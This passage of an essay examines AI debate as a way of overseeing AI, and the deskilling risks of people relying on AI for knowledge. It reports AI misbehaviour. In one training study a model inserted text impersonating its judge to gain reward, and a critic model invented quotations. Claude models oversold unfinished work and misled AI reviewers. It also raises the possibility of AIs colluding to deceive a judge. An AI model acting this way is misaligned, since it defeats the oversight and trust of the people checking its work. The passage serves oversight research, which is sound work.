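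Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A liar who says that it is prime can split the claim into two, that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and that it has none above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

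The judge can't just side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a long and correct argument. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw when its conclusion is false, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is fatally wrong, checking 50 steps at random finds it only 5% of the time. If at least 100 steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, 50 checks would almost certainly find an error in an argument for a false conclusion.

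Many important decisions probably don't rest on arguments of either kind. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients may have good grounds for being 90% sure of a diagnosis, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest AI can win with a feasible amount of computing, even if its opponent uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that humans can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

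### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and their later co-authors return to splitting up claims, but no longer ask Bob to find the false one. Leaving out some details of the scoring, their protocol works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into sub-claims that together would establish it.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
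3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that sub-claim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a human can judge.
5. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and loses points if she was wrong. A larger error is worth more.

Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true but gives the conclusion a 0% chance, because it depends on all ten being true. If Alice picks one sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time out of ten. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

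But if all ten sub-claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains only 0.1 points, even though Bob has completely rejected a true conclusion. Each further layer of sub-claims could shrink her gain tenfold. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In a *ρ*-stable argument, if each sub-claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong.

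If a conclusion requires ten sub-claims to all be true, *ρ* is 10, so a 1% doubt about each can become a 10% doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, in a case where two-thirds do. For that claim, *ρ* is 4, because a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared.

If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol may reject it. Erring that way is sensible with a new drug, but it could be harmful where the best available argument is long and delicate. The proof also assumes the human's judgment at the last step is correct, and its bound on the compute Bob needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim per layer. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors later found and fixed by changing the definition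 of stability.

### Training an AI to write answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also try to prevent obfuscation by rewarding an AI for solutions that a weaker checker can follow. In a prover-verifier game, they train a small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones and a larger model to write solutions that the small one can evaluate. A Lean proof is an extreme case, since a simple program can check every step.

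People still have to judge the whole solution, but it should be easier to read. The hope is that people can follow whatever a small model can follow, and that models will keep writing clearly on questions without known answers. Elasky and colleagues note that these games are designed to make reasoning legible rather than to ensure that conclusions are true.

### What happened when people judged debates

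Two studies from 2024 became models for later experiments on debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text the judges couldn't see. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But debate helped less when the judge could see the text, so some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence. Kenton and others found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

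Researchers often compare debate with a single adviser, an AI that argues for one answer and is right about half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions of each kind. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

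| How often human judges were right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science claims, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science claims, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science claims, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both studies, debate improved people's judgments, but a single adviser didn't. Advisers did harm partly by talking people out of correct answers. When judges of COVID-19 claims started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they kept their answer only 49% of the time. Sceptics gained about as much from debate as other judges, but they also improved with a single adviser. The advantage of debate was therefore clear only for people with mainstream views.

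Still, a judge who is right 58% or even 70% of the time is a poor guide to whether two drugs are safe together. Judges could do better by withholding a verdict when they feel unsure. In Carro and colleagues' study, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts met that standard.

Style can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less affected.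 But training an AI to win debates would also reinforce whatever sways the judge.

### What happened when AI judged debates

People can't read millions of debates, so developers will want weaker AI models to judge most of them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. It measures ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. Even with the best number of intermediate models between overseer and overseen, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. The debate figure is the highest, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would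 get by guessing between two answers. More encouragingly, better judges did better in most of the debate tests, and more capable debaters were not much harder to judge.

The results for newer judges are mixed. With no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% in Carro and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three, perhaps partly because models share errors, even across model families, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found.

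Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the mixed results. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as testimony instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a critic plausibly helps only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks what it says. One critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

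Weak judges may also do better if the AIs cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreements step by step. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger judges.

These experiments used debate to judge finished answers, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution, and the researchers held back the correct answers to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

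When a critic trained alongside the model, the model didn't develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the slightly higher peak, because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned tricks. It won almost every debate by writing at length until the researchers limited its word count. When they made the judge weaker, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, although adding a rebuttal from the first player helped the judge. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, learned only slowly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will normally teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict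 them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge is weak.

### Trusting a system because of its training and tests

Perhaps nobody needs to check the claim about the new drug. People trust a pharmacist partly because of how her university trained and examined her, and a developer could ask for the same kind of trust. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what such an argument would have to show for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might falsify its results:

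- The AI has become good at debate.
- An AI that does well at debate is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest once the company puts it to work.
- The company uses it where a few errors won't cause disaster.

The second claim is the hardest to test. An AI that says what is true and an AI that says whatever its judges will accept give the same answers when the judges catch every mistake, so no test on such questions can distinguish them. Their answers differ only where the judges miss mistakes. Barnes and Christiano expect that, where nobody knows the right answer, almost any incentive will tend to reward what sounds plausible to human supervisors. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the goal as a model that behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check.

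A correct answer may be poor evidence that a model can be trusted on harder questions, because a shortcut that works on an exam question may be useless for a new drug. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges looked for solutions to scientific problems that avoided the reasoning the problems were supposed to test, such as finding a number by repeatedly narrowing down a range instead of doing the analysis. Judges from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions, and one from OpenAI flagged 46%. The judges also missed shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them, which is where people would most need their help.

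There is some evidence that current systems behave worse where checking is hard. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold unfinished work, mostly on tasks that were large or difficult to check, and their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that had been told to look for that kind of cheating. This is one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced. The researcher thought these particular problems would probably shrink within a year, but that similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as a good answer.

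Research on weak-to-strong generalisation is more hopeful. When developers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong, the strong model can end up more accurate than the weaker one. So a system doesn't have to copy its supervisor's mistakes, but researchers could see this only because they knew the right answers.

The experiments with human judges have the same limitation. They used questions that experts could answer and the judges couldn't, which is a good way to test whether a method can help laypeople judge experts' claims. Nobody has tested whether a method can help experts judge the claims of an AI that knows more than they do, and Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to tasks without checkable answers. Researchers could learn more by recording an AI's predictions about new drugs now and comparing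 them with later clinical trials. This would give a track record on claims that nobody could check when the AI made them, though only on those that are eventually tested.

### Where the trust goes

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on human-moderated debate, expresses the hope that the human will understand why each answer is correct, "not deferring much to the model itself". This happens when a debate exposes a false claim. For example, the judge who divides 51 by 3 doesn't need to trust Alice or Bob.

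But if Alice had said 18 and Bob had not objected, the judge would have counted no primes. She would have believed Alice because she thought a capable opponent had looked for a mistake and would have gained by finding one. She would have been trusting Bob, and the rules that gave him a reason to look, instead of Alice. If Alice and Bob were AIs cooperating to deceive the judge, as Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AIs might, Bob's silence would not be evidence for Alice's claim.

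Using a critic is still worthwhile, because a critic is easier to test than a claim about a new drug. Researchers can plant serious mistakes in sound analyses and count how many the critic finds. Suppose half of all analyses contain a serious mistake, and the critic never objects to a sound one. If it finds 60% of the mistakes, an analysis it doesn't object to has a 71% chance of being sound. If it finds 95%, the chance rises to 95%. The judge's verdicts need similar tests, since a correct objection doesn't help if the judge rejects it.

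These tests produce track records on checkable cases, which again may not predict performance on uncheckable ones. The researchers can plant only mistakes they understand, and the analysis of the patient's new drug may contain one they don't.

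## What people lose when they depend on AI for knowledge

Researchers have to know what a sound drug analysis looks like before they can plant a realistic mistake in one. The pharmacists who compile reference books and the people who score a chatbot's answers need the same kind of knowledge. If they come to rely on AI too, they may gradually lose it, and the patient's call to her pharmacist would be much less useful.

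### Why relying on others can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that relying on other people is often more rational than thinking for oneself. He believes, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor needs rebuilding, though he has the evidence for neither. He could look into any one of his beliefs but not all of them. He argues that a layperson has a good reason to believe something if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if she couldn't follow the expert's evidence. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

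Someone who insisted on settling everything for herself would end up with crude, untested beliefs. Hardwig even says that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on her illness and diagnose herself. She can ask other doctors which specialist is best, but then she depends on them as well.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. He suggests that perhaps only the group, not any single member, knows the result.

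A group like this has two protections that AI could weaken. First, every chain of reliance has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Second, bias does less damage among experts than between an expert and a layperson, because other experts can test the arguments and detect the bias. If the patient's doctor, her pharmacist and the editor of the reference book all ask the same chatbot about rare drug pairs, she can consult all three and still get only one opinion, and perhaps none of them has looked at the evidence. Using different chatbots would help only a little, because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

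Depending on AI for knowledge could do harm in three ways. Individuals may lose the skill to check answers, a profession may lose its variety of beliefs and methods, and one mistake may reach everybody at once. Each can happen without the others. For example, pharmacists who kept their skills could still pass on the same AI mistake if they were too busy to check.

### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

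During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four centres in Poland that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years' experience on average. Once the centres had the software, they switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

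| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less focused when they worked without help.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it compares two periods and other things changed between them. In January 2022 Poland suspended a screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out nearly twice as many examinations. The doctors may have been in more of a hurry, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The last row of the table adds to this suspicion, because the rate with AI was still below the old rate without it,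 even though AI had raised detection by about 8 points in 20 earlier randomised trials. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

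A longer study had a different result. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, using matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 endoscopists and was not randomised, so the study can't settle the question either.

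*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI, and more large adenomas too. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. It seems at least as likely that sicker patients were examined in the rooms without AI, since a cancer is usually easier to see than a tiny growth. But the letter is right that finding more tiny growths can raise a detection rate without preventing any more cancer.

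To find out whether AI causes deskilling, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without it for several months, then test them all unaided.

### Learning, memory and critical thinking

Researchers have run randomized trials on how AI affects learning, though mostly over minutes or weeks. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several, including one by Bastani and colleagues on school mathematics and one by Barcaui on what people remember. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested software developers learning to use an unfamiliar code library. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a technical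 topic and write an essay on it. In each trial, researchers randomly assigned who could use AI and later tested everyone without it.

| Trial | Participants | Result on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 | Scores 17% lower after an ordinary chatbot; no clear difference after one that gave hints |
| Barcaui | 120 | 11 points lower with AI, 45 days later |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | 50% with AI, 67% without |
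| Liu and colleagues (second experiment) | 585 | 71% with AI, 77% without |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | 54% with AI, 50% without, a week later |

These designs show causation, at least for the task and the people in each trial. They show that the effect of AI depends on the conditions. Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot the solutions in advance, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants' pay didn't depend on being right, and 61% said they used the chatbot mainly to get answers. Contractor and Reyes paid students partly for their performance and gave everyone the same 35 minutes. Their students used AI mostly for explanations, and spent less time writing and more time reading.

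The effect of a particular way of using AI is harder to determine. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had asked the AI for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored it solved 89%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it may have been more determined to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average effect of AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial as causal, but the differences between kinds of user as only descriptive.

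According to Anthropic, the gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. Programmers need that skill to catch an AI's mistakes. The trial was small, though, and it tested people new to the library, not experts who might forget what they knew.

Some of the best-known studies are much weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays, and reported weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. In their *Comment on* the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that it needed about 159 participants. Only 18 took part in the last session, which was meant to show lasting effects. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy rather than less thinking. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a study by Gerlich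 of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. That is a correlation, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, varied the price of AI help at random. Players improved less when help was cheap than when they had none, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

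Fan concludes that no study so far supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials are small and specific, and the companies with data on millions of users see what people produce with AI but not what they can do without it.

### Fewer ideas, and the same mistake everywhere

Marchal and colleagues worry that people who rely on similar AI systems will come to frame problems and weigh evidence in similar ways, but they argue for this rather than measure it. Contractor and Reyes measured one form of it by comparing the wording of their students' essays, and found that the essays of students with AI were no more alike than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but each student wrote only one essay with AI, and many wrote their own text. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a whole profession consults the same systems for years.

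A simple model shows how variety could disappear. Suppose 50 of 1,000 doctors use an unusual treatment, and a tenth of all doctors retire and are replaced each year. If every newcomer copies an older colleague at random, the number using the unusual treatment stays at about 50. If every newcomer asks an AI that always recommends the most common treatment, the number falls to about 17 after ten years and 6 after twenty. Even if only half of them ask the AI and the rest copy colleagues, it falls to about 18 after twenty years. This loss would happen even if the AI's advice were the best available for each patient at the time.

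Abandoning an unusual treatment would be an improvement if it were worse than the usual one. But when nobody yet knows which treatment is best, variety is valuable because doctors can't compare a treatment that everyone has abandoned. An AI could slow the loss of variety by describing the alternatives, and Marchal and colleagues think well-designed systems could bring neglected knowledge to more people.

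Relying on a shared source creates a danger of shared mistakes, even when the source is more accurate than the people it replaces. Suppose that each pharmacist is wrong about 5% of drug pairs, independently of the others, and that a chatbot is wrong about 2%. A patient who asks one pharmacist is better off if the pharmacist uses the chatbot. But if she asks three independent pharmacists and goes with the majority, she will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. If all three use the chatbot, she will be wrong 2% of the time however many she asks, and no disagreement among them will warn her. Real pharmacists read the same textbooks, so their errors aren't fully independent, but the advantage of asking several still shrinks as they come to share a source.

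AI systems can also pass a mistake to one another. In an example from Marchal and colleagues, an AI writing a stock market report picks up a fictional social media story about a company's collapse. Other systems read the report and repeat the story until it seems to have many sources.

One advantage of a shared source is that its developer can correct a mistake for everyone at once. Lean's developers had a fix for their kernel bug within an hour of hearing about it, whereas someone would have to correct a thousand pharmacists with different misconceptions one by one. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and the tests of correlated errors don't show how often shared mistakes spread through a profession unnoticed.

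### How a track record can outlive the skill behind it

If the people who check a system's answers become less skilled, they will miss more of its errors, and its track record will improve. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 of a chatbot's answers about drug interactions and never mark a right answer wrong:

| | Real errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewers | 50 | 90% | 45 |
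| Reviewers who have lost skill | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| The same reviewers, worse chatbot | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Between the first row and the last, the chatbot's real error rate rises from 5% to 8%, while its recorded rate falls from 4.5% to 4%. People who defer to it because of its record will defer more, and so get even less practice at checking. Even if reviewers keep their skill, the record can become outdated if nobody produces checked answers about new drugs.

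The Polish endoscopy study suggests that researchers could overestimate AI's benefit if doctors' unaided skill declines after they start using it. In examinations after the software arrived, detection was 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it, an apparent gain of about 3 points. But detection with the software was still about 3 points lower than the doctors' unaided rate before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials have made AI look better than it is because the doctors in the comparison group had already got used to it. This concern depends on the decline in unaided skill being real, which is uncertain.

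Education has a clearer example of a record that improves as skill declines. Fan describes data from 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and their results went up on unsupervised tests and down on supervised ones. A school that saw only the unsupervised results would have thought its students were learning more. The data are observational, but the most plausible explanation seems to be that students used AI on the tests where they could. Fan also cites a report that educators handed over the grading in nearly half of their AI conversations about assessment, so in some classrooms AI may be marking work that AI wrote.

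People are also slow to notice when a source no longer deserves their trust. Students who never saw the correct answers kept trusting an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row. *PAUSE* notes that losing the ability to evaluate answers is especially hard to detect, because people need that ability to notice the loss.

There is some evidence for each step, but the whole cycle is still a hypothesis. It should be weakest where errors become obvious regardless of anyone's skill, as when a program crashes or a forecast fails in public. It should be stronger for drug interactions, where harm is easy to miss.

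### Calculators, tutors and specialists

One reply is that people have lost skills to machines before and been better off. Few people can do long division quickly or find their way around an unfamiliar city without a phone map, and hardly anyone minds. If the AI will always be available and does the job better, the loss that tests measure by taking it away may not matter.

This reply works for many skills. Nobody needs to practise long division to check calculators, because engineers can verify them in other ways, and a driver whose phone sends her down a dead end finds out at once. But spotting a chatbot's mistake about two drugs takes the knowledge people would be giving up. Fan adds that schools adapted to earlier machines by teaching the more demanding work that machines couldn't do. Students now delegate that work too. In a study of about 575,000 student conversations with Anthropic's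 AI, creating and analysing were the most common kinds of task.

Others reply that AI can teach people as well as replace them. Contractor and Reyes's trial supports this, as does a 968-person trial in which participants practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor also seems to have avoided most of the harm of the ordinary tutor. So AI can teach people who want to learn and have the time. But the patient who wants to know whether to take her pills tonight will not learn much pharmacology from a one-word answer. None of these trials tested whether people became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

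A third reply is that most people don't need to know how to check anything, as long as a few trained specialists do. Hardwig's argument supports this, since laypeople have never checked drug interactions themselves. Dellsén argues similarly in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts, even if it isn't for everyone.

This seems the most promising of the three replies, but it won't happen by itself. The Polish endoscopists were highly trained specialists, and their skills may still have declined. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after working with an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. If AI takes over the routine work on which juniors used to learn, a profession could still have experts for twenty years and then have no one trained to replace them.

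### What could keep the checks working

Marchal and colleagues propose several remedies, of which four bear most directly on these risks.

*Demonstrable competence* would require an AI to meet an agreed standard in a field before people use it widely there. Experts would supervise the tests and update them as knowledge changes. This guards against outdated records but not against experts losing their skill, because those experts would be setting the tests.

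*Falsifiability* would require an AI to show how it weighed conflicting findings and when its conclusion would no longer hold. A chatbot might tell the patient that its answer holds only if her kidneys work normally, which would be immediately useful to her. But Marchal and colleagues accept that such explanations can misdescribe a model's reasoning and lead people to trust the model too much.

Better provenance systems, which would trace information as it passes from one AI to another, are the best available defence against a false consensus. They would not help people keep their skills, and Marchal and colleagues warn that provenance records could be used for surveillance.

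*Knowledge sanctuaries* would be protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge, maintained by libraries, universities and similar bodies. A sanctuary for drug interactions would give testers answers that no chatbot had influenced, so it addresses the feedback problem more directly than the other proposals do. It would go out of date with every new drug unless somebody paid skilled people to keep adding to it, and Marchal and colleagues do call for investment in librarians, academics, journalists and others who do this work.

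Spot checks would be cheaper. Each year, a hospital could pick 300 of its chatbot's answers at random and have pharmacists answer the same questions before seeing the chatbot's answers. If the error rate had risen from 2% to 6%, they should find about 18 errors instead of 6, a difference that would hardly ever occur by chance. The hospital could also test the pharmacists by mixing in wrong answers prepared in advance. If they caught only half of these, it could double the number of real errors on record, which would bring the 25 errors in the second row of the table back to 50. This correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

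Experts also need practice without AI. Lange thinks that people who weigh an AI's verdict against their own reasons will keep their expertise better than those who let the verdict replace those reasons. That is plausible, but only if they form a view before they see the verdict. How much practice they need is unclear. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell after the software arrived, even though they did nearly half of their examinations without it. In Japan, a similar share of examinations was unaided, and the detection rate did not fall.

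Practising without AI also carries risks for patients. If the software helps, a doctor working with it switched off may miss an adenoma that it would have found. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recordings of old examinations and looking up the results afterwards. Pharmacists could practise on questions about drug pairs that turned out to be dangerous, writing down their own answers before looking at the chatbot's.
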